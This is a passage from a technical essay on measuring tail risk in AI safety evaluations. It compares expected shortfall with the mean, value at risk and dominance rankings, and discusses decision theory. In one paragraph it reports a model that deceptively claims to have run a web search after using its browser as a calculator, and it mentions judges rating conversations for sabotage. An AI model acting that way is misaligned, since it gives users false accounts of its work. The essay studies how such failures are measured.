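where γ is a positive number that sets the degree of risk aversion. The formula replaces each score with an exponential, averages the results and converts the average back to the original scale. With γ = 0.05, the exponential is 1 for a score of 0, about 1.65 for a score of 10 and about 148 for a score of 100. The measure approaches the mean as γ shrinks towards 0 and the maximum as γ grows without limit.

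The table compares the measures on the two faults, using t = 0.05 and γ = 0.05.

| Measure | One fault | Two independent faults | Two faults that always coincide | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Value at risk | 0 | 100 | 0 | No |
| Expected shortfall | 80 | 103.2 | 160 | Yes |
| Entropic | 38.6 | 77.2 | 135.6 | No |
| Maximum | 100 | 200 | 200 | Yes |

The mean of the total is 8 whether or not the faults coincide, but expected shortfall and the entropic measure are both higher when they do. Whether a safety score should also be higher then depends on the reasons for being averse to risk, which the axioms don't specify.

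The maximum would be 100 even if a fault of that severity occurred only once in a million sessions. A language model that samples its words at random can produce almost any text with some tiny probability, so the true maximum would be close to the top of the scale for nearly every model and useless for comparing them.

The entropic measure violates subadditivity when the faults coincide, because the combined figure of 135.6 is more than twice the 38.6 for one fault. It also violates positive homogeneity, because raising the harm from a fault tenfold, from 10 to 100, raises the figure about 75 times, from 0.51 to 38.6. These violations are an advantage for an evaluator who considers large harms disproportionately bad. A drawback is that γ depends on the units. If scores are rescaled from 0–100 to 0–10, γ must be ten times as large to express the same attitude to risk. A tail fraction of 5%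 means the same on both scales and is far easier to explain to readers of the results.

### Checking forecasts against later outcomes

Developers might want to forecast a model's tail harm before release and check the forecast against what happens afterwards. Statisticians have a requirement for this, separate from coherence, called elicitability. Suppose a forecaster predicts x, the outcome is h, and the forecaster receives a penalty S(x, h). A statistic is elicitable if there is a penalty function S whose expected value is lowest exactly when x equals that statistic. Evaluators can then rank forecasters by their average penalty.

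The mean is elicitable, for example with the squared error (x − h)² as the penalty. Quantiles are elicitable too, with an absolute error that weights forecasts above and below the outcome differently. The penalty has to match the statistic. For the fault that causes a harm of 100 in 4% of sessions, the correct forecast of the mean is 4. Its expected squared error is 384, compared with 400 for a forecast of 0. With the ordinary absolute error, the expected penalty is 7.68 for the correct forecast and 4 for the forecast of 0, so evaluators would prefer the forecaster who predicts no harm.

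*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows the same problem in a simulation with 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset. One simulated forecaster knew how the asset behaved and always predicted its true mean, while a second predicted 0.05 every day. The second forecaster had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a much higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07).

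Gneiting also proved that no suitable penalty exists for expected shortfall on its own. The proof uses the economist Kent Osband's discovery that if two distributions share the same value of an elicitable statistic, every mixture of them must also have that value. This is because the expected penalty under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected penalties under the two distributions, so a forecast that minimises both also minimises their average.

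Expected shortfall fails this condition. With t = 0.1, a model that always scores 5 has an expected shortfall of 5. A second model scores 10 on 5% of outputs and 0 on the rest, so its expected shortfall is also 0.05 × 10/0.1 = 5. If a system sends each request to one of the two at random with equal probability, 2.5% of outputs score 10, 50% score 5 and the rest score 0. The worst tenth averages (0.025 × 10 + 0.075 × 5)/0.1 = 6.25. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, extended the negative result to the maximum and to every weighted average of expected shortfalls at different tail fractions, except the mean.

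The solution is to ask for two numbers. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of penalties for a forecaster who predicts both the value at risk, v, and the expected shortfall, e. In harm scores, the essential part of one of them is

S(v, e, h) = exp(−e) × (v + max(0, h − v)/t − e − 1)

The terms v + max(0, h − v)/t form the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, whose average reaches its minimum, ES(t), when v is the value at risk. At that v, the expected penalty is exp(−e) × (ES(t) − e − 1). Its slope with respect to e is exp(−e) × (e − ES(t)), which is negative when e is below ES(t) and positive when e is above it, so the best forecast is e = ES(t).

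For the ten scores from 0 to 9 used earlier, with t = 0.4, the correct forecasts are v = 1 and e = 3.75. Their expected penalty is −0.024, and lower is better. If v stays at 1, the expected penalty rises to −0.015 for e = 5 and to 0.102 for e = 2. This function penalizes underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, which may suit safety work, but others in the family weight the two errors differently. Fissler and colleagues regard the choice among them as an open practical question.

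A developer who publishes only a forecast of expected shortfall cannot expect a fair ranking against a rival's forecast. According to *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), only joint estimates of expected shortfall and value at risk are comparable. If a measure combines expected shortfall at several tail fractions, such as 5% and 0.1%, the forecaster can supply the value at risk at each one. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that such combinations are elicitable when forecast together with enough additional numbers.

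Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, suggest a simpler two-step approach. The evaluator first checks the forecast of the value at risk, then treats that value as fixed and checks the mean of the outcomes at or above it. The mean is elicitable, so squared error works for the second step. However, their proof assumes continuous distributions, and ties at the cutoff can make that mean differ greatly from expected shortfall.

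Evaluators can still compare two models directly by calculating the expected shortfall of each from its scored outputs. They can check a single forecast for a whole month the same way, provided that the harm distribution stays stable and the month yields enough outputs. Elicitability matters when the forecasts change, for example with each day's mix of users, and each forecast has too few outcomes to estimate a tail.

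Even when a statistic is not elicitable, evaluators can test whether a series of forecasts is consistent with the outcomes. Fissler and colleagues warn that such tests can favour a crude forecaster. In their simulation, the mean return of an asset changed every day. One method used the current mean, and another used only the long-run distribution of returns. Over 250 days, the traditional tests tended to accept the cruder method, because its forecasts were correct given the little information it used. A developer who predicts the same tail harm every day could pass such a test for the same reason, even if a rival predicted the bad days.

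A direct comparison of average penalties can reveal the difference. It also lets a regulator decide who bears the burden of proof. The regulator could pass a bank unless its forecasts are demonstrably worse than those of a standard method, or only if the bank can show that they are better. Fissler and colleagues compare the stricter rule to the approval of medicines, where a trial that demonstrates superiority is the most convincing evidence. For AI systems, the standard method could be to forecast from replayed conversations, as Williams and colleagues do.

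An evaluator who wants a coherent measure that can be checked against outcomes as a single number cannot use expected shortfall. Ziegel showed that expectiles are the only measures that meet both requirements and depend only on the distribution. An expectile is the value x at which the average excess above x, multiplied by a weight τ, equals the average shortfall below x, multiplied by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 it is the mean, and for harm scores it is coherent at any τ from 0.5 upwards. With τ = 0.95, the fault that causes a harm of 100 in 4% of sessions has an expectile of 44.2, which is harder to interpret than its expected shortfall of 80.

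## When expected shortfall separates two models, and when it repeats the mean

Two hypothetical models, A and B, have the same mean harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Model A scores 2 on half of its outputs and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Model B scores 100 on 0.5% of its outputs, 1 on 50% and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.005 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.0.

Their expected shortfalls are far apart. At t = 0.05, every output in A's tail scores 2, so its expected shortfall is 2. B's worst 5% consists of the 0.5% that score 100 and another 4.5% that score 1:

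ES(0.05) = (0.005 × 100 + 0.045 × 1)/0.05 = 10.9

At t = 0.01, A's figure is still 2 and B's is (0.005 × 100 + 0.005 × 1)/0.01 = 50.5.

Other common summaries don't reveal B's catastrophes. If any score above 0 counts as a failure, the failure rates are 50% for A and 50.5% for B. Value at risk makes B look safer, at 2 for A and 1 for B at both tail fractions, because B's catastrophes are rarer than either fraction.

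Expected shortfall separates A and B because it excludes the mildest 95% of outputs. Those outputs contribute 0.9 to A's mean but only 0.455 to B's, so the worst 5% contribute 0.1 and 0.545 respectively. Two models with equal means can have different expected shortfalls only if their outputs outside the tail contribute different amounts to the mean.

### Harm that is rarer than the tail fraction

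For many safety evaluations, no harm lies outside the tail at all. Let 0 be the lowest possible score and let p be the probability of any score above it. If p is at most t, then at least a fraction 1 − t of outputs score 0, so the quantile function is 0 from u = 0 to u = 1 − t. Its integral over the tail therefore equals its integral over the whole range, which is the mean. Dividing by t gives

ES(t) = E[H]/t, if p ≤ t

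On a scale that starts at m instead of 0, the same argument applied to H − m gives ES(t) = m + (E[H] − m)/t.

Bourigault and colleagues prove this result in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, under the heading "Rare failures make CVaR a mean". They work with returns, so their condition is that the probability of a return below the maximum is smaller than the tail fraction. If harm is measured as the distance below the maximum return, their formula becomes the one above. They studied how to allocate a limited number of test queries, and when failures are this rare, the best allocation for estimating the mean is also the best for estimating expected shortfall.

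In this regime, expected shortfall at t = 0.05 is twenty times the mean, so both measures rank models the same way, and any fix improves both by the same percentage. Expected shortfall also dilutes rare catastrophes as much as the mean does. The trivial fault from the earlier example still adds a hundred times as much to the score as the one-in-a-million catastrophe.

Pass/fail scores are worse still. If a model fails with probability p and each failure scores 1, the formula for any t is

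ES(t) = min(1, p/t)

For pass/fail scores, expected shortfall is the failure rate divided by t, capped at 1. At t = 0.05, Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate of 0.47% on the chat service would become 0.094. The model's 5.33% failure rate on its own would become 1, the same value as for a model that complied with every harmful request. For such scores, expected shortfall therefore never adds information to the failure rate, and it loses information when the rate is above t.

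With graded scores, expected shortfall departs gradually from the mean divided by t as the share of harmful outputs rises above t. In an example from Bourigault and colleagues, restated in terms of harm, an output scores 1 with probability 0.04, 0.5 with probability 0.08, and 0 otherwise. At t = 0.1, the tail is the worst 10% of outputs, slightly less than the 12% that cause some harm. Expected shortfall is (0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.5)/0.1 = 0.7, while the mean divided by t is 0.8. A failure rate just above t is therefore not enough to make the two measures differ much.

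An evaluator can check how close a result is to the rare-failure regime by calculating t × ES(t)/E[H], the share of all harm that comes from the worst fraction t of outputs. At t = 0.05, this share is 10% for Model A and 54.5% for Model B. If it is close to 100% for every model in a comparison, the expected shortfalls add almost no information beyond the means. The check also works with continuous scores, where few outputs may score exactly 0 but most may score close to it.

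### A catastrophe and a trivial fault with the same expected shortfall

Model C scores 100 with probability 0.0001, Model D scores 1 with probability 0.01, and both score 0 otherwise. Both have a mean of 0.01, but one in 10,000 of C's outputs is catastrophic, while D's worst output is trivial.

C and D both have failure rates of at most 0.01, so their expected shortfalls both equal 0.01/t whenever t is at least 0.01. Both are 0.2 at t = 0.05 and 1 at t = 0.01. Expected shortfall, which clearly separated A from B, therefore cannot separate C from D at either level.

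Below t = 0.01, which is D's failure rate, the two models have different expected shortfalls. Every output in D's tail scores 1, so D's expected shortfall stays at 1. C's continues to grow as 0.01/t, reaching 10 at t = 0.001 and 100 at t = 0.0001. To make a catastrophe visible in expected shortfall, t has to be smaller than the probability of the minor failures that would otherwise share the tail with it, but it can be larger than the catastrophe's own probability.

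The same reasoning gives a rough rule for choosing t. Suppose a catastrophe with score S has probability p, and the rest of the tail consists of minor failures with score b. Then

ES(t) = b + p × (S − b)/t

Expected shortfall is the average score of the worst fraction t of outcomes. If that fraction includes a catastrophe with probability p and score S, and the rest are minor failures that score b, the catastrophe doubles expected shortfall from b to 2b when t = p × (S − b)/b. For a one-in-a-million catastrophe that scores 100 and minor failures that score 1, t is 0.000099, or about one in 10,000. At larger values of t, the minor failures account for most of the expected shortfall.

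### Setting the tail fraction against the failure rate

Tail fractions are usually much larger than that. Abhishek and colleagues average the worst 5% of prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of energy systems often use values between 0.01 and 0.1. The paper's method trains a single language model to work at different values of t, and its main experiments use values from 0.1 to 0.9. At t = 0.9, the tail includes all but the mildest tenth of outcomes.

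Failures in everyday use can be far rarer. Williams and colleagues tracked a deceptive behavior they call calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. In real conversations with GPT-5.4, this occurred in 0.0352% of cases, so a 5% tail is about 140 times as large. If an evaluator scored this behavior alone, expected shortfall would be a rescaled mean for any t of at least 0.000352.

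Williams and colleagues also consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Such failures would make up two millionths of a 5% tail. Even if each scored the maximum of 100, they would add only 0.0002 to expected shortfall.

A customary level can still suit a test built from difficult prompts. If a third of the outputs contain some harm and the judge grades them finely, the worst 5% of outputs contains only the most severe of the harmful ones. The same t may therefore be informative on a stress test and useless on ordinary conversations with the same model. Evaluators who report expected shortfall should report the failure rate next to it, so that readers can tell which case applies.

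Liu and colleagues found no standard procedure for choosing t in any of the fields that use the measure. They report that analysts typically take the value from a regulation or try several values and see how much the results change. They also mention research that infers a person's t by finding the value that makes an observed sequence of that person's choices most likely. That method could show how cautious users are, but everyday choices are unlikely to show much about how people view one-in-a-million risks.

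Developers who can choose t can pick the value that makes their model look best. Take a variant of Model D that fails twice as often, so that its mean is 0.02. At t = 0.05, its expected shortfall is 0.4 and Model C's is 0.2, so C looks twice as safe. At t = 0.01, both are 1. At t = 0.001, the variant's is still 1 and C's is 10. C's developer could truthfully report the 5% figure and make C look safer. Fixing t before the test prevents this, provided whoever fixes it has some idea of the failure rates.

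Expected shortfall also depends on which outputs t is a fraction of. Liu and colleagues take the worst fraction t of the possible answers to each prompt, then average the results over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always leads to a harm of 100 and the others never cause harm. The per-prompt expected shortfall is 100 for that prompt and 0 for the rest, which averages to 0.1 at every t, exactly the mean. If the evaluator pools all outputs first, expected shortfall at t = 0.001 is 100. Averaging over prompts therefore gives extra weight to rare bad answers to a typical prompt but not to rare bad prompts.

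### Publishing the whole curve

An evaluator can plot ES(t) for all values of t instead of choosing one. The table gives some points on the four models' curves.

| t | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 50.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

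The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, because on an ordinary axis everything below t = 0.01 would occupy a hundredth of the width. If both axes are logarithmic, the rare-failure regime appears as a straight line, ES(t) = E[H]/t, which falls by a factor of ten whenever t grows by a factor of ten. The line ends at the failure rate, so a reader can find that rate on the graph. In the table, C follows the line down to t = 0.0001, while D leaves it at 0.01.

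An alternative is to plot t × ES(t), the amount that the worst fraction t contributes to the mean. C's curve reaches its full height of 0.01 at t = 0.0001, while D's reaches it only at t = 0.01. Plotting the product also avoids dividing by a very small t, which magnifies any error in the scores.

Some evaluations publish a list of quantiles instead. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) covers 700 harmful prompts and uses a classifier to estimate the probability that each response is harmful. The paper reports the share of responses with an estimate above 0.4, along with the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. This is much more informative than a single rate, but quantiles, like value at risk, don't measure how severe the outcomes beyond them are. For Model B, those seven percentiles would be 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which don't show the outputs that score 100. Adding the expected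 shortfall at t = 0.01 would reveal them.

### Ranking by second-order dominance

Curves are harder to rank than single numbers. One strict rule is to prefer one model to another only if its expected shortfall is no higher at any t and lower for at least one t. This is second-order stochastic dominance applied to harm.

If a model has lower expected shortfall at every tail fraction, the formula from Guan and colleagues shows that it also has a lower average excess over every threshold x. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives the converse. People who dislike harm, and for whom each additional point is at least as bad as the one before, will all prefer that model or be indifferent, even if they disagree about how quickly harm gets worse. This is because their dislike of a harm score h can be built from a straight line and terms of the form max(0, h − x).

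Model D dominates Model C under this rule, whatever the choice of t, because its expected shortfall is lower at every t below 0.01 and equal at every other t. First-order dominance does not rank the pair. It requires one model to have quantiles at least as low as the other's everywhere, but D's are higher between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles and C's are higher beyond that.

Model A does not strictly dominate Model B. At t = 0.5, A's expected shortfall is 2 and B's is 1.99, and B's stays slightly lower for every t between 0.495 and 0.505. Someone who ignored the first point of harm in each output would prefer B, whose remaining harm averages 0.005 × 99 = 0.495, compared with 0.5 for A. Few people would care about that difference, but it is enough to rule out strict dominance despite A's large advantage in the tail.

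Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues at IBM (2024) relaxed the rule in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* to deal with such near misses. In terms of harm, they compare two models' curves of t × ES(t). They square the gap between the curves, add it up over all t, and find the share of the total that comes from the region where the supposedly better model is worse. A share of 0 means dominance. The share for Model A over Model B is about two in a million, so A "almost" dominates B. To rank many models, they average each model's share over its comparisons with all the others, which removes the need for a threshold.

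Their first experiment covered 12 language models on about 5,000 test instructions. They used eight automatic metrics to score how well each response matched a reference answer. They converted each score to a percentile among the responses of all models and combined the percentiles in a weighted geometric mean. They then compared the dominance ranking on this combined score with a ranking by mean win rate, which measures how often a model does better than its competitors but not by how much. Flan-T5, an older Google model, ranked sixth by mean win rate and close to last by dominance.

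The second experiment tested five openly available models for toxic language. Each model generated ten completions for each of about 20,000 prompts, half of them toxic, and an automatic service rated the completions on six kinds of toxicity. When only the completions were rated, MosaicML's MPT 30B ranked safest, followed by Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. When the ratings also took the prompt into account, Falcon 40B moved to second. The first-order and second-order rankings on the combined set of prompts were identical.

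This is weaker evidence for tail averages than it may seem. Flan-T5's fall shows that win rates can hide bad failures, but win rates ignore the size of failures, which the ordinary mean takes into account. On toxicity, second-order dominance ranked the models in the same order as first-order dominance, so considering tail averages changed nothing. The percentiles also understate severity, because an output far worse than all others gets almost the same percentile as the next worst. The researchers also ranked the models on each toxicity metric separately, without percentiles, and got the same order. But they used the negative logarithm of the toxicity probability, which stretches differences among harmless outputs. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 are 2.3 points apart on that scale, while 0.5 and 0.99 are only 0.7 apart.

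Relaxed dominance can also miss rare catastrophes. At every t below 0.01, Model C has a higher expected shortfall than the variant of D that scores 1 on 2% of outputs, but that region is only a hundredth of the range over which the squared gaps are added up. C's share of violations is about 0.3%. The strictest threshold that Nitsure and colleagues use is 8%, so their test would rank C, the model with the catastrophes, as safer, just as the mean does. The relaxed rule allows large violations in a tiny tail as readily as tiny violations in the middle. Evaluators concerned about catastrophes would have to restrict the comparison to small values of t or measure the gaps on a logarithmic axis.

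A later paper, *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024), compares language models on several metrics at once without first merging them into one score. Its test can therefore account for whether a model's failures on different metrics occur together. However, the test uses a first-order dominance criterion, so it does not compare tail averages.

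### Weighting several tail fractions

An evaluator can also combine several tail fractions into a single number, for instance by averaging the expected shortfalls at t = 0.05 and t = 0.001. This average is 2 for Model A and 55.45 for Model B, and 5.1 for Model C and 0.6 for Model D, so it separates both pairs.

Such averages are spectral risk measures. The general form is

R(H) = ∫ q(u) × w(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1

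where the weight w(u) is never negative, never decreases as u increases, and has an average of 1. The mean has w(u) = 1 throughout. Expected shortfall has w(u) = 1/t in the tail and 0 elsewhere. Every spectral measure is coherent, and if one model dominates another in the second-order sense, no spectral measure can rank it as worse.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lists several smooth weights, including a linear one, w(u) = 2u, and an exponential one, w(u) = λ × exp(λu)/(exp(λ) − 1). These avoid the abrupt cutoff at 1 − t, but the problem of scale remains. The linear weight is never more than 2, so no output can count for more than twice its share of the mean, and C and D both get a value of about 0.020. The exponential weight has a maximum of about λ. With λ = 10, C and D are nearly tied at 0.100 and 0.095, while with λ = 1,000 their values are 9.5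 and 1.0. The maximum weight therefore works much like 1/t in expected shortfall. If the weight is almost constant over all the outputs that cause any harm, the spectral measure is again a rescaled mean.

Chittepu and colleagues also found that the mean and the tail can move in opposite directions. They trained a small language model to reduce harm, weighting it as expected shortfall does, and compared it with one trained by an established method that limits average harm. A separate model, trained on human preferences, scored the harm. The tail-weighted model had a lower tail average but a higher mean, and both differences were about five times their standard deviation over three training runs. Because the harm scores varied continuously, mild outputs could affect the mean without entering the tail, which cannot happen in the rare-failure regime.

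### Reporting frequency and severity separately

When failures are rare, the mean is the failure rate multiplied by the average severity of a failure, and expected shortfall is that product divided by t, so neither measure shows how much each factor contributes. Reporting the two factors separately distinguishes C, which fails on 0.01% of outputs with an average severity of 100, from D, which fails on 1% with an average severity of 1.

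However, this method fails to separate A and B. Model A causes some harm on 50% of outputs, with an average severity of 2. Model B causes some harm on 50.5% of outputs, with an average severity of 1.98. B's many minor harms dilute its catastrophes in the average severity, just as they do in the mean. Expected shortfall at a small t and the two separate factors therefore fail on different pairs of models.

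A higher threshold for what counts as severe helps with both pairs. *Bloom*, a testing tool from Anthropic (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), uses a judge to rate each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the model shows a given behaviour, such as sabotage. Its main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more, and it can also report the average score. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues compared 16 models this way on four behaviours, with 100 conversations in each set of tests. However, a single threshold treats a 7 and a 10 alike, and one conversation is already 1% of a set of 100.

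Eshra and colleagues argue more generally that evaluations should relate a behaviour's severity to its probability. They do this with the exceedance probability, which is the probability that a score reaches or passes a chosen threshold. The table instead uses scores strictly above three thresholds.

| Model | Above 0 | Above 1 | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 50.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
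| C | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| D | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows which two models produced catastrophic outputs, without using a tail fraction. Readers may also find "0.5% of outputs score above 10" easier to understand than an expected shortfall of 10.9. Eshra and colleagues caution that such probabilities depend on the prompts. Their own figures come from artificially generated prompts, so they are suitable for comparing models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

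Exceedance probabilities still don't measure how far a score lies above the threshold. If Model B's worst outputs scored 20 instead of 100, its row in the table would stay the same, but its expected shortfall at t = 0.01 would drop from 50.5 to 10.5.

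## Whether the worst outputs should count for more than their share

At t = 0.05, expected shortfall gives each output in the worst 5% twenty times the weight it has in the mean, and gives every other output no weight. Evaluators need a reason to prefer those weights, because a severe output already raises the mean in proportion to its severity. The argument for replacing mean harm has four steps:

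1. Catastrophic outputs account for much of what matters about a model's safety.
2. Mean harm understates them.
3. Expected shortfall does not.
4. Evaluators should therefore try to reduce expected shortfall instead of mean harm.

Suppose "much of what matters" means much of the expected harm. On a scale that stops at 100, the one-in-a-million catastrophe makes up about 1% of the mean, and the trivial fault that scores 1 on 1% of outputs makes up the rest. If the catastrophe is a million times as bad as the fault, and the scale goes high enough to record this, the catastrophe adds 1 to the mean and the fault adds 0.01. The catastrophe is then about 99% of the mean, so step 2 is false.

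With the scale capped at 100, step 2 is true but step 3 is false. Failures affect fewer than 5% of outputs, so expected shortfall at t = 0.05 is twenty times the mean, and the catastrophe still makes up about 1% of it.

Steps 2 and 3 are more likely to hold when minor harm is common. Model B scored 100 on 0.5% of its outputs and 1 on half of its outputs. Catastrophes therefore account for 50% of its mean but 92% of its expected shortfall at t = 0.05. Whether 50% is too low depends on whether 100 is the right score for a catastrophe.

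### One harm of a million, or a million harms of one

The main objection to giving the worst outputs extra weight is that a mean of properly scaled scores already counts one harm scored 1,000,000 as much as a million harms scored 1. If a published average hides catastrophes, the cause may be pass/fail scoring or a low maximum score, and evaluators could correct the scores and keep the mean.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, offers a way to score how bad a harm is. An evaluator asks what chance of the catastrophe would be exactly as bad as a harm scored 1 that is sure to happen. If the answer is one in a million, the catastrophe scores 1,000,000. An evaluator who then gives the catastrophe extra weight contradicts their own judgement that the one-in-a-million chance and the sure harm are equally bad.

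The objection is weaker if scores measure an amount of harm, such as the number of people injured. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can account for both preferences only by assuming that extra money is worth less and less to each of them, which is wrong about Bob. Likewise, an evaluator might agree that 1,000 injuries are exactly ten times as bad as 100 and still want to avoid a gamble that could lead to 1,000.

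### Irreversible harm and unreliable probabilities

The permanence of a harm is a reason to give that harm a higher score, rather than to give the tail extra weight. Expected shortfall treats a permanent harm and a repairable one alike if a judge gives both a score of 50.

Permanent harm weakens one common defence of the mean, that good and bad luck roughly cancel out over many outputs, because they can't cancel out if one event ends the process. Suppose each output has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing such an event, independently of the others, and the model produces a million outputs a day. The chance of at least one event within a year is about 31%. A developer would need to know this figure, and a tail average over single outputs does not provide it.

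A better reason to use expected shortfall is that the evaluator may distrust the estimated probabilities. Even an evaluator who cares only about the true mean, and does not think catastrophes deserve more than their share, may doubt the estimate of that mean. Föllmer and Weber describe how Gilboa and Schmeidler relaxed the axioms of expected utility to allow for such doubt. Their decision-maker considers a set of possible probability distributions and judges each option by its worst expected result. Expected shortfall is the special case in which the set contains every distribution made by reweighting the estimated one without multiplying any probability by more than 1/t.

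That set is an odd description of evaluators' uncertainty. If a minor fault occurs 500 times in 10,000 independent test outputs, they know its frequency to within about 10%, but a catastrophe that occurs once could easily be five times as common as its rate in the test. Expected shortfall allows the same maximum factor for both. When all failures together are rarer than t, it multiplies both probabilities by the full 1/t, so it adds no extra caution for the less certain estimate. Evaluators who rely on this argument should also base t on how wrong their probabilities might be rather than on how much they dislike risk.

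### Distorting probabilities instead of scores

The remaining reason to give the tail extra weight is risk aversion, which Bob has and Alice lacks. Expected utility theory represents risk aversion by transforming the outcomes and leaving the probabilities alone. *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) developed an alternative that transforms the probabilities instead. Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, can transform both.

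A harm score can be treated as a series of steps up from 0. The mean is found by multiplying each step's size by the probability of a score at least that high, then adding the results. Yaari's theory replaces that probability, s, with g(s), where g is a distortion function that rises from 0 to 1. Expected shortfall uses g(s) = min(1, s/t). The table applies this function to the ten scores from 0 to 9 with t = 0.4.

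| Step | Size | Probability of reaching the top of the step | Distorted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 to 9 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The original probabilities give a mean of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.6, and the distorted ones give an expected shortfall of 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.75.

Bassett, Koenker and Kordas (2004), in *Pessimistic Portfolio Allocation and Choquet Expected Utility*, describe such distortions as a form of pessimism. They concede that it is odd for people to accept a set of probabilities and then deliberately distort them before acting. They prefer Yaari's reading, in which the distortion is part of how people decide when they know the risks, not a mistake about how likely the outcomes are.

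### A filter that reverses the ranking

Any such distortion violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. According to this axiom, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when both have the same chance of being replaced by a third option.

Suppose an evaluator must choose between two models. Model P scores 10 on 20% of outputs and Model Q scores 100 on 0.6%, and both score 0 otherwise. At t = 0.05, P's expected shortfall is 10 and Q's is 0.006 × 100/0.05 = 12, so the evaluator picks P.

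Adding a filter that blocks half of all requests at random, with a harm score of 0 for each blocked request, makes the evaluator switch to Q. P now scores 10 on 10% of requests, so its expected shortfall is still 10. Q scores 100 on only 0.3%, so its expected shortfall falls to 6. But the filter treats P and Q the same way and changes nothing for the requests that get through. Q has the lower mean both without the filter (0.6 against 2) and with it (0.3 against 1).

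In practice, two evaluators could test the same models on the same requests and disagree about which is safer only because one includes blocked requests in the total and the other leaves them out.

Yaari replaces this axiom with one about mixing the payments instead of their probabilities. A simple case for harm scores is a safeguard that halves the severity of every output. P's expected shortfall falls to 5 and Q's to 6, so P is still better. Another economist, David Schmeidler, keeps the original form of the axiom but applies it only to options that are comonotonic, meaning that no change of circumstances makes one better and another worse. Bassett and colleagues find the axiom more compelling with this restriction, although they don't suggest that such options are common in finance.

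### Buchak's defence

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test case for whether it is irrational to violate the independence axiom. He asked people to choose between two lotteries, L1 and L2, and then between two others, L3 and L4.

| Option | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| L2 | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| L3 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
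| L4 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Most people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. These choices cannot both maximise expected utility, whatever values a person assigns to the three sums, because L3 and L4 are L1 and L2 with an 89% chance of $0 replaced by an 89% chance of $1 million.

Buchak argues that these people may be rational. On this view, a rational agent has beliefs about what is likely and desires for particular outcomes, but must also decide how much risk of a bad result to accept for the chance of a better one. Buchak represents this decision with a risk function, r. A gamble with two outcomes is worth the value of the worse one plus r(p) times the difference between them, where p is the probability of the better one. If r(p) = p², a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth 0.25 × 100 = $25 to someone who values money linearly. If r(p) = p, the theory reduces to expected utility.

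Buchak also uses a result by the economist Matthew Rabin to show that curved utilities can't explain ordinary caution. Someone who refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, and whose utility for money never curves upwards, must also refuse a coin flip that risks $1,000, however large the prize. This is a good reason not to put all risk aversion into the scores. The reason is weaker in safety evaluation, where the main concern is very large harms and few evaluators would object to a scale that rises steeply at the top.

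Expected shortfall is an extreme case of Buchak's theory, with a risk function that is 0 until p reaches 1 − t and then rises in a straight line to 1. In Allais's problem, the worst 5% of L3 averages $800,000, so an agent who applied expected shortfall to the winnings at t = 0.05 would choose L4, as most people do. But the worst 5% of outcomes in both L1 and L2 are all $0, so the agent would be indifferent between them, even if the top prize in L1 rose to a billion dollars. Most people choose L1 because they care about the larger prize when the risks are nearly equal. Their choices support giving extra weight to bad outcomes, but not ignoring good ones.

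Buchak also concludes only that risk aversion is permissible, which is too weak to support step 4. If rational people may differ in their risk functions, an evaluator who prefers the mean makes no mistake either.

### Objections to risk-weighted choice

Critics have questioned both the intuitions behind this theory and its consequences. James Joyce attributes Allais's pattern to irrational habits such as exaggerating losses. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds by citing a study in which 14 of 38 people showed the pattern over health outcomes. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons that fitted Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fitted Joyce's, and three mixed the two. The intuition therefore has some support as a considered view, but the sample is very small.

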